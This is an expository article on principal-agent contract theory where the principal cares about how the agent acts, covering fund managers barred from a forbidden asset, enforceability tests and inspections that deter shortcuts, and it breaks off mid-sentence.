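# Principal-agent contracts when the principal cares how the agent acts, not only what the agent produces

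## The standard contract problem and what changes when conduct matters

A principal-agent problem arises when a principal gives a task to an agent, who then chooses how to carry it out. Examples include employers and employees, clients and lawyers, and patients and doctors. The two may want different things, and the principal can rarely watch closely enough to know what the agent did. Contract theory is the branch of economics concerned with how the principal should set the agent's pay under these conditions. In the standard problem, the principal cares about the result and what it costs in pay, but some principals also care how the agent got the result.

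In a mutual fund, an investor supplies the money, a manager trades with it, and a board of directors sets the manager's fee. The board wants the investor to do well, but it may also want the fund to avoid a particular asset, however profitable, perhaps because the issuing company is under sanctions. *Optimal contract for a fund manager, with capital injections and endogenous trading constraints* (Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou, 2018) models this situation. The board is the principal, because it designs the contract, and the manager is the agent. The investor is neither, and may not object to the forbidden asset.

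### The pieces of the problem

The output of the manager's work is the fund's wealth on the final date. The manager's strategy is a full trading plan: how much of each asset to hold at every moment, given what the market has done so far and how much money the fund then has. A contract is a rule, fixed at the start, that turns what the board can observe into the manager's pay. The board in this model sees the final wealth and the public market prices but not the trades, so it cannot write the ban into the contract and dock the manager's pay for a breach. (Real investment mandates often do list forbidden assets. The model deals with the harder situation in which nobody can check the list against the trades.)

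A workable contract has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the manager expect at least as much from the contract as from the best alternative job. Incentive compatibility requires that, once the manager has signed, following the board's preferred strategy be at least as good for the manager as following any other. Otherwise, the board should not expect the manager to follow its recommendation. Many models add limited liability, the rule that pay can never be negative, so the manager never owes the board money.

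Economists call the problem of hidden actions moral hazard. They measure it by comparing the first best, which is what the principal could achieve by dictating the agent's actions, with the second best, which is the most the principal can achieve when only pay can influence those actions. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the example of a repairman whose effort, *a*, sets the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine earns money in proportion to its running time. Effort lowers the repairman's utility by *a*², and the repairman also dislikes risk. An owner who could dictate effort would demand *a* = 1 and pay a flat 1/4. An owner who sees only the running time *x* does best with the pay rule (2*x* + 1)²/16, and the repairman responds with an effort of 1/2. Joint welfare, with the repairman's utility counted at half weight, drops from 3/4 to 9/16.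 Welfare falls because the repairman has a reason to exert effort only if pay varies with running time, but running time depends partly on luck, and a person who dislikes risk values an uncertain wage at less than its average.

### Two objectives

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture, set out the standard problem in three lines. The principal chooses a pay rule *s* and an effort level *e* to solve

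$$\max_{s,\,e}\; E[\,x - s(x)\mid e\,]$$

subject to

$$E[u(s(x)) - c(e)\mid e]\;\ge\;E[u(s(x)) - c(e')\mid e']\quad\text{for every other effort } e',$$

$$E[u(s(x)) - c(e)\mid e]\;\ge\;\bar U.$$

Here *x* is output and *s*(*x*) is the pay for that output. *E* is the average over chance outcomes, given the effort. The agent gets utility *u* from money and bears a private cost of effort *c*(*e*). The line with *e*′ is the incentive compatibility constraint, and the line with Ū, the value of the agent's alternative, is the participation constraint. Effort affects the principal's objective only through *x*, so the principal would be indifferent between two ways of working that gave the same distribution of output for the same pay.

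Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou replaced the objective with

$$\max_{C}\; E\big[\,J(\pi) - C(X_T^{\pi})\,\big].$$

The strategy is π, and *X* with the superscript π and subscript *T* is the wealth it produces by the final date *T*. *C* is the contract, so the second term is the manager's pay. *J*(π) is what the strategy is worth to the board before it pays the manager. It is random, since it may depend on how the market turns out, but it may also depend on π in ways that do not show up in the final wealth. The manager, not the board, chooses π, so π must maximise the manager's own expected pay under *C*. That expected pay must be at least *u*₀.

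Setting *J*(π) equal to final wealth gives the standard objective. For the board with a ban, *J*(π) is the investor's utility of final wealth if the manager never invests in the forbidden asset, and minus infinity otherwise. The infinite penalty represents the ban because no gain in wealth can make up for a breach.

This objective keeps pay outside *J* and subtracts it at the end, whereas in Holmström's 1979 model the principal's utility applies to what is left after pay. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou concede that putting pay inside *J* might make more economic sense, but they keep it outside because the mathematics becomes far harder otherwise.

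### Private cost, effect on output, and direct concern

An action can matter in a contract problem for three separate reasons, and it is easy to run them together. It may be costly to the agent, it may change the output, and the principal may care about it for its own sake. Chiusolo, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing and duality-corrected contracts for volatility control*, work with a general model in which each has its own symbol. Leaving out discounting, their agent chooses actions β over time to maximise

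$$E\Big[U(\xi) - \int_0^T c_t(\beta_t)\,dt\Big],$$

where ξ is the final payment and *c* the agent's private cost, and their principal maximises

$$E\Big[U_P(\xi) - \int_0^T c^P_t(\beta_t)\,dt\Big],$$

where *U*<sub>P</sub>, the principal's utility, may also depend on the output, and *c*<sup>P</sup> is the principal's own cost of the agent's actions. The effect on output is in neither integral. It enters through the drift of the output (its average rate of change) and its volatility (the size of its random movements), both of which the agent's actions can alter.

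In Holmström's model, the parties disagree because work is unpleasant for the agent. The owner cares about the repairman's effort only because it affects output. In the fund, the board objects to the manager buying the forbidden asset, even though the purchase may greatly increase wealth. The manager doesn't mind buying it, and the purchase takes no effort because Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou leave effort out of their model.

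An example from Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, shows how much the extra term can matter. An agent has three possible actions, and the output is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs, and pay cannot be negative. The last column, calculated from the paper's numbers, gives the smallest average pay that makes each action a best choice for the agent, assuming an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.

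| Action | Agent's cost | Chance of output 0, 1, 7 | Average output | Least average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1/6, 5/6 | 6 | 2.5 |

A principal who cares only about output and pay should aim for action 3, with a bonus of 3 when the output is 7 and nothing otherwise. This leaves the principal with an expected 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, compared with 4 − 1 = 3 from action 2. Suppose that action 3 involves conduct the principal dislikes, and that avoiding it is worth 2 to the principal. Action 3 is then worth 1.5, so the principal should switch to action 2 and pay 1 for any output above zero, even though the figures in the table are the same. The better the agent is at producing output through the conduct the principal dislikes, the more a bonus for high output harms the principal.

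### Why the simple contract fails

The standard problem is easy to solve when the agent is risk-neutral. The principal can let the agent keep the entire output in return for a fixed sum, which Dütting and colleagues describe as selling the project to the agent. The agent then bears every consequence the principal cared about, and so chooses as the principal would have. In the example, the price would be 4, the average output of action 3 minus its cost. Limited liability rules out the sale because an agent who pays 4 and draws an output of 1 loses money, and risk aversion makes the sale unattractive to the agent. Both are obstacles to carrying out the sale, but the reasoning behind it is sound as long as the principal cares only about the output.

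Selling the project to the agent no longer works when the principal cares about conduct. The agent picks action 3 because it maximises output less cost, and ignores the harm that action does to the principal, who still bears it after the sale. If the principal's dislike of action 3 is worth 2, the sale leaves the principal with 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 available from inducing action 2 by ordinary pay.

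The fund has its own version of the easy answer. Suppose for a moment that there is no ban, and that the board values only the investor's utility of final wealth, *U*(*x*). The board can then pay the manager in proportion to that utility:

$$C(x) = u_0\,\frac{U(x)}{E[U(X_T^{*})]},$$

where *X*\* is the wealth produced by the strategy the board likes best. A risk-neutral manager maximises the average of *C*, which is the average of *U* times a constant. The manager therefore ranks strategies exactly as the board does, and the expected pay comes out at *u*₀. As Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou point out, this goes on working from any later date and any level of wealth, so the investor can even add money halfway through without upsetting the incentives.

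The formula needs a positive utility function, such as the square root of wealth. Some common utility functions are negative everywhere, which makes the constant negative too, so the rule as written would reward losses. Paying a fixed sum plus a positive multiple of the utility corrects the incentive, but pay can then fall below zero.

The ban is a much bigger difficulty. Suppose the fund can hold cash, which earns nothing, and two risky assets, one permitted and one forbidden, whose prices move independently. Each risky asset has an expected return of 1% a year and a volatility of 20%, and the investor's utility is twice the square root of wealth. The standard formula for such portfolios implies that the board's preferred strategy under the ban is to keep half the fund in the permitted asset and half in cash. A manager whose pay is proportional to the investor's utility will instead put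 half in the permitted asset and half in the forbidden one. That portfolio gives the investor a higher expected utility, so the contract pays the manager more, on average, for breaking the ban.

The board cannot keep the manager out of the forbidden asset by reshaping the fee schedule if pay still depends only on final wealth. In a market this simple, a manager whose pay rises smoothly with wealth but at a decreasing rate always holds the two risky assets in the same ratio. A different schedule changes how much risk the manager takes but does not remove the forbidden asset. The exception is when the asset's expected return happens to be exactly what its correlation with the permitted asset would justify, so that the manager has no use for it anyway. The board also cannot pay in proportion to *J*, because *J* depends on trades that the contract cannot mention.

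This particular contract fails, but others may succeed. The one that Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou constructed for the fund also uses the final prices of both assets, including the forbidden one. But the board can no longer give the manager its own objective and let the manager work out what to do. It has to decide what conduct it wants and then look for a pay rule that makes that conduct the manager's best choice.

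### How conduct entered the theory

In Holmström's early model (1979), which extends work by James Mirrlees, the principal's utility depends only on wealth, while the agent's depends on both wealth and the agent's action. Its best-known result is that any evidence about the agent's action, however noisy, allows a better contract if it adds to what the output already shows.

Economists at that time usually replaced the requirement that the agent choose the best action with a weaker one, that the agent could not gain from a small change of action. Mirrlees had shown that this substitution is not always valid. In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983), Grossman and Hart proposed finding the cheapest contract that induces each action and then comparing the actions. When the agent's utility separates into a part for pay and a part for the action, finding the cheapest contract is a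 convex programming problem, which standard methods solve reliably. The procedure suits a principal who cares directly about conduct, because that concern enters only when the actions are compared. The calculation with the table above worked this way. The procedure is less useful with a fund manager, who has far too many possible strategies to go through one at a time.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom moved in 1987 from a single choice of effort to choices made over time. They were partly responding to an awkward finding of Mirrlees's, that a flat wage combined with a savage punishment for extremely bad results can come as close as one likes to the first best. Hardly anyone is employed on such terms. In the lecture Holmström explained what is wrong with sharp thresholds by way of a salesperson with a monthly target, who near the end of the month may push sales into the next one, either because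 the target is already safe or because it is out of reach. Pay that is linear in total sales gives the same reward for one more sale whatever has happened so far. Under the assumptions of the 1987 model a linear rule is in fact optimal, and in its simplest form the agent's share of output is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''},$$

where *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² the amount of noise in the output, and *c*″ the rate at which further effort becomes more costly. The agent in that model controls the drift of the output and has no say over its volatility.

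A fund manager chooses how much risk to take, and the literature on delegated portfolios models this choice. *Optimal Contracts in a Continuous-Time Delegated Portfolio Management Problem* (Ou-Yang, 2003) derives a contract with a fixed fee, a share of the assets under management, and a bonus or penalty based on the fund's performance against a benchmark portfolio. The benchmark must be active, meaning its holdings change over time. *Optimal risk-sharing with effort and project choice* (Cadenillas, Cvitanić and Zapatero, 2007) lets the agent control both effort and volatility, and derives pay that resembles a financial option. It addresses the first-best problem, in which the agent's actions are not hidden.

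The principals in this portfolio literature still judged the manager only by wealth, although Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on agents with several tasks already had a principal who values effort that the available measures miss. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou brought a principal with concerns beyond wealth to delegated portfolios, in an article first drafted in February 2018 and published in 2019. To do this, they had to make substantial concessions. Their manager is risk-neutral and bears no cost of effort, their general result does not guarantee limited liability, and the contract may use all the market information that the manager has. The model that Chiusolo and colleagues set out in July 2026 allows for both a risk-averse agent with private costs and a principal who cares directly about how the agent acts.

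## Stating the objective and choosing the target strategy

A board that dislikes an asset has to decide how strongly to object to it and in what form. That decision goes into *J*, the value of a strategy to the principal before subtracting the agent's pay, and *J* determines which strategy the contract should aim to induce. Published models express a concern with conduct as a ban, a penalty on each unit of the conduct, or an amount that the agent should stay close to.

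### A ban, a price or a target amount

With a formula for the investor's utility filled in, the infinite penalty that Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou use for the fund becomes

$$J(\pi)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(X_T^{\pi})^{\gamma} & \text{if the strategy never holds the forbidden asset,}\\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

γ is nonzero and less than 1, and 1 − γ is the investor's relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly the investor dislikes gambling a given share of wealth.

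A ban suits clearly defined conduct that no profit can excuse, however small the breach, such as dealing with a sanctioned company. It works badly when the agent can't be sure of avoiding a breach. A ban scores a breach as minus infinity, and minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so a strategy with a tiny chance of a breach scores as badly as one that breaches every day. For example, if a board banned its fund from ever falling below its starting value, the fund could hold only cash.

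The second form comes from electricity supply. A producer pays a customer to use less power at peak times, but customers respond erratically, and the producer has to adjust its generation to follow them. Aïd, Possamaï and Touzi (2019), in *Optimal electricity demand response contracting with responsiveness incentives*, cite a furniture store with a peak demand of 1,300 kilowatts that cut its use by 78 kilowatts on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Their producer maximises

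$$E\Big[U\Big(-\xi-\int_0^T \theta X_t\,dt-\frac{h}{2}\langle X\rangle_T\Big)\Big],$$

where *X* is the customer's consumption, θ the cost of generating a unit of energy, and ξ the payment to the customer, which is negative if the customer pays. The last term contains the quadratic variation of consumption, the sum of its squared movements over the period, which measures how erratic it was. Each unit of quadratic variation costs the producer *h*/2, whether it is the first unit or the hundredth. The utility function *U* makes the producer risk-averse, so volatility also does some harm indirectly.

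A price suits conduct that does harm in proportion to its amount and is expensive to eliminate. The customer can make consumption steadier by keeping to a routine, but each further improvement is harder. If *b* is the share of the original variance that remains, the customer's cost in this model is proportional to 1/*b* − 1. Halving the variance then costs 1 unit, cutting it to a tenth costs 9, and no finite effort removes it altogether. When either party is risk-neutral and the producer can dictate the customer's effort, the best choice for a single use of electricity is

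$$b=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda h}}\Big),$$

where λ is larger the more cheaply the customer can steady that use. With λ*h* = 4 half the variance remains, and with λ*h* = 100 a tenth does. If λ*h* is 1 or less, the effort isn't worth making at all.

In the third form the principal names an amount. Baldacci and Possamaï (2021), in *Governmental incentives for green bonds investment*, model a government that issues both conventional bonds and green bonds, which finance environmental projects. The government wants an investor to hold an amount *G*<sub>i</sub> of each green bond *i*, and maximises

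$$E\Big[U_P\Big(X_T-\sum_i\int_0^T \kappa\,(G_i-\pi_{i,t})^2\,dt-\xi\Big)\Big].$$

*X*<sub>T</sub> is the final value of the investor's portfolio, π<sub>i,t</sub> the holding of bond *i* at time *t*, ξ the payment to the investor, and κ the weight the government puts on its targets. Because the gap is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty, and very small gaps carry almost no penalty.

The formula treats an excess of €10 million as being as bad as a shortfall of €10 million, so it suits a principal who objects to both. A government that would be happy for the investor to exceed the target should penalise only shortfalls.

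The amount in the formula is usually not the holding that the government should try to bring about. The investor has a preferred holding α and bears a cost of β(π − α)²/2 for moving away from it, and the government has to compensate the investor for that cost. Leaving returns and risk aside, the total of the two penalties is smallest at

$$\pi=\frac{2\kappa G+\beta\alpha}{2\kappa+\beta}.$$

If the investor prefers €10 million, the government wants €20 million, and 2κ equals β, the best holding is €15 million. A government that needs €20 million has to set κ very high or name a larger amount.

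### The fund with and without the ban

Suppose that cash earns nothing, the permitted asset has an expected return of 6% a year and a volatility of 20%, and the forbidden asset has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 25%. The correlation between their returns is 0.5. The board believes that a typical investor has a relative risk aversion of 2, so γ = −1.

With this kind of utility and an unchanging market, the best plan keeps a constant fraction of the fund in each asset. The board can compare such plans by their certainty-equivalent growth, which is the guaranteed annual growth rate that the investor would find exactly as good as the risky portfolio. It equals the expected return minus half the risk aversion times the variance. For a fraction *f* in the permitted asset and the rest in cash,

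$$g(f)=0.06f-\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 0.20^2 f^2=0.06f-0.04f^2.$$

This is largest where 0.06 = 0.08*f*, which gives *f* = 0.75. The target strategy is therefore to keep 75% of the fund in the permitted asset and 25% in cash. The expected return is 4.5%, the deduction for risk is 2.25%, and the certainty-equivalent growth is the remaining 2.25%.

Without the ban there are two fractions to choose. The covariance of the two assets is 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.025, so

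$$g(f_1,f_2)=0.06f_1+0.08f_2-\big(0.04f_1^2+0.0625f_2^2+0.05f_1f_2\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each fraction to zero gives

$$0.08f_1+0.05f_2=0.06,\qquad 0.05f_1+0.125f_2=0.08,$$

and the solution is *f*₁ ≈ 0.467 and *f*₂ ≈ 0.453.

| | Permitted asset | Forbidden asset | Cash | Expected return | Volatility | Certainty-equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 75% | 0% | 25% | 4.50% | 15.0% | 2.25% |
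| Without the ban | 46.7% | 45.3% | 8.0% | 6.43% | 17.9% | 3.21% |

The ban costs the investor about 0.96% a year. Over ten years, an investor who puts in $100 gets the equivalent of a guaranteed $125 with the ban and $138 without it.

The cost is this high because the permitted asset is a poor substitute for the forbidden one. Given their correlation and volatilities, the permitted asset accounts for only 0.5 × (25/20) × 6% = 3.75 percentage points of the forbidden asset's expected return. The investor can't get the other 4.25 points from the permitted asset. The cost also depends on the investor's relative risk aversion, which the board has to guess. If it is really 4, the best permitted holding is 37.5% and the ban costs only 0.48% a year, because such an investor would have bought less of the forbidden asset anyway.

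### What a penalty of the wrong form does

Suppose that instead of imposing a ban, the board subtracts a penalty of 2 cents a year from its objective for each dollar held in the forbidden asset. The calculation is then the same as if the asset's expected return were 6% rather than 8%, and the board's best portfolio becomes 60% in the permitted asset and 24% in the forbidden one. Because this result comes from the board's objective and not from the manager's incentives, even a perfectly obedient manager would buy the asset that the board meant to exclude.

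A high enough price keeps the asset out, and in this market 4.25 cents is just enough because it cancels all of the extra reward. But if the forbidden asset's expected return rises to 9%, the same price leads to a holding of about 11%. A board that relies on a price has to keep revising it as prospects change, and the objective fails exactly when the forbidden asset is most tempting. That seems unacceptable for sanctions, but it may fairly describe what the board wants for an asset it merely finds distasteful.

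The opposite mistake is to ban behavior that the objective should only penalize. An electricity producer that banned volatility would be asking its customer for an infinitely costly effort, when it may be more sensible to remove half of the volatility. In the green-bond model, the investor must, for technical reasons, hold at least a small positive amount of every bond. If the government banned one of the conventional bonds, every strategy would therefore score minus infinity, and the government could not choose among them.

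An infinite penalty also makes a one-dollar breach as bad as a breach involving half the fund, so once a breach has occurred, the objective gives no reason to keep it small. Because the penalty outweighs any loss to the investor, the board can maximise *J* without noticing that the ban has become very expensive. To find that cost, it has to solve the problem again without the ban.

### Covering the whole strategy

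So far the target has been a fraction of the fund. For a fund that starts with $100 million, the board could instead have asked for $75 million in the permitted asset on the first day, and then for the dollar amounts the plan implies as prices move. Both instructions require the same holdings as long as nobody adds money. If the investor pays in another $20 million on the first day, the required holding rises to $90 million under the fraction but stays at $75 million under the schedule of dollar amounts.

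Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou therefore treat a strategy as a rule for every time, market history and level of wealth, including levels that the fund would never reach by following the plan. Their ban applies to the whole rule, so a plan that would buy the forbidden asset only after a large deposit still scores minus infinity. The part of *J* that measures utility depends only on the wealth that grows from the starting capital, so by itself it doesn't determine how much of the permitted asset to hold at other levels of wealth. The natural choice at those levels is to hold 75% of the fund in the permitted asset, because the board would choose that if it were starting there.

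They illustrate the danger with what they call a fake optimal contract. It pays the manager *u*₀ if final wealth is exactly what the target strategy would have produced, given how the market moved, and nothing otherwise. In their market only one trading strategy is sure to produce that wealth, so the manager follows it. The contract works as intended until the investor adds money, which the board did not expect. If the manager then trades sensibly, the fund will end above the required figure and the manager would be paid nothing, so the manager does best by losing or stealing the surplus.

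Neither the board nor the manager knows when the deposits will come or how big they will be, so Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou require that the target strategy remain the manager's only best choice from any date and any level of wealth. This condition is demanding, and a fund that accepted no new money could use a weaker one.

### Why the designer and the investor may disagree

Deposits are a particular worry because the investor may not share the board's aims. Mutual funds often fix their fees in advance, and an individual investor can only accept the terms or decline to invest. The board has reason to keep investors satisfied because they will otherwise move to a competitor. But an investor who loses 0.96% a year because of the ban might add money even if the deposit would tempt the manager to break the rule, or for that very reason.

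A regulator can be in the same position as the board, as can a university that does not want its endowment in fossil fuel or tobacco shares. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou also give the example of an investor who signs a long contract and leaves the money to successors, who can add to it but can't withdraw it before the contract ends.

In all these cases *J* should contain the designer's concerns, including the investor's welfare. If the board copied the investor's utility into *J*, the ban would disappear and the target would become the portfolio with 45% in the forbidden asset. Whether the ban is justified depends on whether the board has the authority to impose such a loss on the people whose money it is, which neither the board's objective nor contract theory settles.

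### The least pay first, then the choice

Some strategies cost more to induce than others, so the strategy with the highest *J* is not always the best target. In Grossman and Hart's two-step procedure, the principal therefore first finds the least pay that induces each action, then compares the actions.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the first step as a linear program, which is the problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For a risk-neutral agent and an action *i* it reads

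$$\min_{t\ge 0}\ \sum_j q_{ij}t_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j q_{ij}t_j-c_i\ \ge\ \sum_j q_{kj}t_j-c_k\ \ \text{for every other action } k.$$

Here *q*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that action *i* leads to output *j*, *t*<sub>j</sub> is the pay for that output, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's cost of taking action *i*. If no pay rule satisfies the constraints, the principal cannot induce the action and drops it from the comparison.

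In the earlier example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7, action 3 costs the agent 1 more than action 2 and raises the chance of an output of 7 from 1/2 to 5/6. The agent will prefer it only if

$$\tfrac13\,(t_7-t_1)\ge 1,$$

so the cheapest pay rule is the bonus of 3 described earlier. That also leaves the agent better off than with action 1.

The program includes the agent's costs, the probabilities and the pay, but not how the principal feels about the action, so caring directly about conduct changes only the second step. If avoiding action 3 is worth *D* to the principal, rather than the 2 assumed earlier, action 3 is worth 3.5 − *D* and action 2 is still worth 3. The principal should therefore switch to action 2 once *D* exceeds 0.5, and doesn't need to recalculate any pay to find this threshold.

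A principal can maximise an objective that depends on actions it never sees, provided it can predict them. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, point out that the principal in these models knows the agent's preferences, and so knows which action the agent will take under any given contract. This is how the board can value the manager's trades without seeing them. If it is wrong about what the manager wants, it will also be wrong about the conduct its contract produces.

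The two steps are fully separate when the principal's objective is a term for conduct minus average pay, as it is for the fund's board. The principal need not be risk-neutral about money, because pay can be measured in units of the principal's own utility, as *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) notes. But the electricity producer and the government have pay and conduct inside the same utility function. Because that function is exponential, a certain cost of conduct factors out and the cheapest contract stays the same. If the cost is random, a risk-averse principal minds paying a lot when the conduct is also doing the most harm, so the concern with conduct can affect the first step too.

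For the fund, the first step is almost trivial. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou observe that multiplying a contract by a positive constant doesn't change how a risk-neutral manager ranks strategies. The board can therefore scale any contract with a positive expected payment until the expected payment equals *u*₀, the least the manager will accept. Every strategy the board can induce then costs the same, so the second step is to maximise the average of *J*. This is why the 75% target could be calculated without mentioning the manager.

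The shortcut works only if the manager has no private costs. The green-bond investor demands more pay the further the government wants to move the portfolio, so the government must consider pay when choosing its target strategy. The board would face the same problem if its fund manager had to do costly research on the permitted asset.

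## Testing whether the desired conduct can be enforced

The linear program that finds the lowest pay may have no solution, however much the principal is willing to spend, so it is better to check before settling on a target strategy. The check requires only the agent's costs and the probabilities of whatever pay can be based on, so the principal doesn't have to try contracts one by one.

### A cheaper mixture

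Suppose an agent can work at three levels. Low effort succeeds with probability 0.2 and costs the agent nothing, medium effort succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs 3, and high effort succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 4. The principal sees only success or failure and wants medium effort. If *b* is the extra pay for success, the agent prefers medium to low effort when

$$0.5b-3\ \ge\ 0.2b,\qquad\text{so } b\ge 10,$$

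and medium to high effort when

$$0.5b-3\ \ge\ 0.8b-4,\qquad\text{so } b\le 3.33.$$

No bonus satisfies both. Any bonus big enough to get the agent out of low effort makes high effort more attractive still.

There is a quicker way to see that no contract can enforce medium effort. An agent who tosses a fair coin to choose between low and high effort succeeds with probability 0.5, just as with medium effort, but at an average cost of 2 instead of 3. Pay depends only on success, so the coin toss earns the same average pay as medium effort under every contract, and the lower cost leaves the agent better off by 1. The agent doesn't need the coin to do better, because if the average of low and high effort is better for the agent than medium effort, then at least one of them is too.

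Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, gave the general condition. As before, *q*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance of observation *j* under action *i*, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's cost. Action *i* is enforceable (the literature says "implementable") exactly when there are no weights γ<sub>k</sub> ≥ 0 on the other actions, adding up to 1, such that

$$\sum_{k\ne i}\gamma_k q_{kj}=q_{ij}\ \text{ for every observation } j,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k\ne i}\gamma_k c_k<c_i .$$

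If such a mixture exists, no contract can enforce the desired conduct. Sekiguchi (2001) remarks in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models* that, surprisingly, some contract can enforce it whenever no such mixture exists.

When the principal observes only success or failure, the condition can be shown on a graph. Each action is a point, with its chance of success on the horizontal axis and its cost on the vertical axis. A string pulled tight underneath the points traces what *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) calls the convexified cost curve, and an action is enforceable if its point touches the string. In this example, the string runs straight from low to high effort and has a height of 2 at a 0.5 chance of success. Medium effort has that same chance of success but costs 3, so its point lies above the string and it can't be enforced. If medium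 effort cost only 1.5, the string would bend down to touch its point, and any bonus between 5 and 8.33 would enforce it.

A principal can sometimes get around the condition by announcing several pay rules without saying which one will apply. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies this approach with agents who judge each action by the rule that pays them least for it. In the example, the principal could announce that it will pay either 10 for success or 10 for failure. Medium effort earns an average of 5 under either rule, which leaves the agent with 2. Low effort earns 2 under the worse rule and also leaves 2, while high effort leaves −2. Medium effort is now among the agent's best choices. But an agent who can toss a coin between low and high effort earns an average of 5 under either rule at an average cost of 2. This leaves 3, so the agent prefers the coin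 toss to medium effort. Dütting and colleagues prove that ambiguity never helps the principal once the agent can randomise. Even when the agent can't, ambiguity fails if a single cheaper action produces the same observations as the target action.

### Why the test works

To enforce action *i*, the principal needs payments *t*<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0 that satisfy

$$\sum_j (q_{ij}-q_{kj})\,t_j\ \ge\ c_i-c_k\qquad\text{for every other action } k.$$

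Suppose a cheaper mixture exists. Multiplying each inequality by γ<sub>k</sub> and adding them gives an inequality whose left side is zero whatever the payments are, because the mixture matches the target's probabilities. The right side is the amount the mixture saves, which is positive. Zero cannot be at least as large as a positive number, so no payments can satisfy every inequality.

The converse uses the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs every linear program with a second one. Since only the existence of payments matters here, the first program can have zero as its objective. Its partner is

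$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_{k\ne i}\lambda_k(c_i-c_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k\ne i}\lambda_k(q_{ij}-q_{kj})\le 0\ \text{ for every } j.$$

Setting every λ<sub>k</sub> to zero always satisfies the partner's constraints, so the theorem implies that if no suitable payments exist, the partner's objective can grow without limit. Dividing any λ that makes the objective positive by the sum of its λ<sub>k</sub> gives weights that add up to 1. By the constraint, the mixture with these weights makes every observation at least as likely as the target does. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so no observation can be strictly more likely under the mixture, and the two distributions must be the same. Because the objective is positive, the mixture costs less than *c*<sub>i</sub>. So if no suitable payments exist, some mixture produces the same distribution as the target at a lower cost.

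This proof assumes finitely many actions and observations, a risk-neutral agent, and a principal who knows the costs and the probabilities. Limited liability doesn't affect which actions are enforceable, although it can greatly affect how much the principal must pay to enforce them. Adding the same sum to every payment doesn't change how the agent ranks the actions, so the principal can always add enough to make every payment nonnegative. For the same reason, the participation constraint never makes an action unenforceable.

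Sekiguchi states the theorem for an agent who may be risk-averse. The principal then chooses how much utility each observation gives the agent, and the inequalities keep the same form. This requires that for every level of utility, however high or low, there is a wage that provides it. If the agent's utility from money has an upper limit, there may be no bonus large enough to satisfy the inequalities.

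Like the linear program, the test leaves out the principal's objective, so the principal's dislike of some conduct doesn't make it easier to prevent through pay. Sekiguchi allows the principal's revenue to depend directly on the action as well as on the observed signal, and suggests this makes sense in a situation where the principal learns what the agent did only long after paying and can't take the money back.

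An action also passes the test if the agent is merely indifferent between it and another action. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou impose a stricter requirement, that the target be the manager's only best choice. No mixture of other actions may then match the target's observations at the same or lower cost. The difference matters for the fund because its manager has no private costs. A flat fee leaves the manager indifferent among all strategies, so every strategy passes the ordinary test, including the ones the board wants to forbid.

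### Honest work and a shortcut

Now suppose the agent can idle, work honestly or take a forbidden shortcut. Success is worth 10 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. The agent is risk-neutral, and pay can't be negative.

| Action | Chance of success | Agent's cost | Chance of a flag | Chance of unflagged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0.2 | 0 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Honest work | 0.7 | 2 | 10% | 0.63 |
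| Shortcut | 0.7 | 1 | 60% | 0.28 |

The first contract to test ignores the flags and pays a bonus *b* for success. The agent works honestly only if 0.7*b* − 2 ≥ 0.7*b* − 1, which is false for every *b*. The cheaper mixture here is the shortcut with weight 1. An ambiguous contract wouldn't help either.

The last two columns of the table describe an inspection that flags 10% of honest or idle work and 60% of shortcuts, regardless of whether the work succeeds. Honest work is now more likely than either alternative to produce an unflagged success. That is enough to pass the test, since no average of 0.18 and 0.28 can reach 0.63. Suppose the principal pays *w* for an unflagged success and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers honest work to idling if

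$$0.63w-2\ \ge\ 0.18w,\qquad\text{so } w\ge 4.44,$$

to the shortcut if

$$0.63w-2\ \ge\ 0.28w-1,\qquad\text{so } w\ge 2.86,$$

and to refusing the contract if

$$0.63w-2\ \ge\ 0,\qquad\text{so } w\ge 3.17.$$

A payment of 4.44 satisfies all three, at an expected cost of 0.63 × 4.44 = 2.8.

No other contract is cheaper. Honest work makes success 3.5 times as likely as idling does, and none of the four combinations of result and flag has a higher ratio. If honest work earns *T* on average, idling therefore earns at least *T*/3.5. For the agent to choose honest work, *T* − 2 must be at least *T*/3.5, so *T* must be at least 2.8. The principal would have to pay the same average of 2.8 if there were no shortcut, through a bonus of 4 for any success. The inspection therefore removes the shortcut at no extra cost beyond that of running it.

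A weaker inspection is a different matter. If it flags only 20% of shortcuts, the chance that a shortcut leads to an unflagged success rises to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agent prefers honest work to the shortcut only if

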